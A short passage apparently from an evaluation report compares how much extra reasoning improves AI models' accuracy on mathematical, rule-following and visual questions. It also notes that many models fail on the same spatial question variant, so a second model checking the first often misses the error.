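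Extra reasoning helped much more with some questions than with others. For Gemini 4 Carbon, a higher reasoning setting raised consistent accuracy from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers.

Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models answered the same variant incorrectly, while the other three variants caused few errors. A second model asked to check the first would often have missed the mistake.
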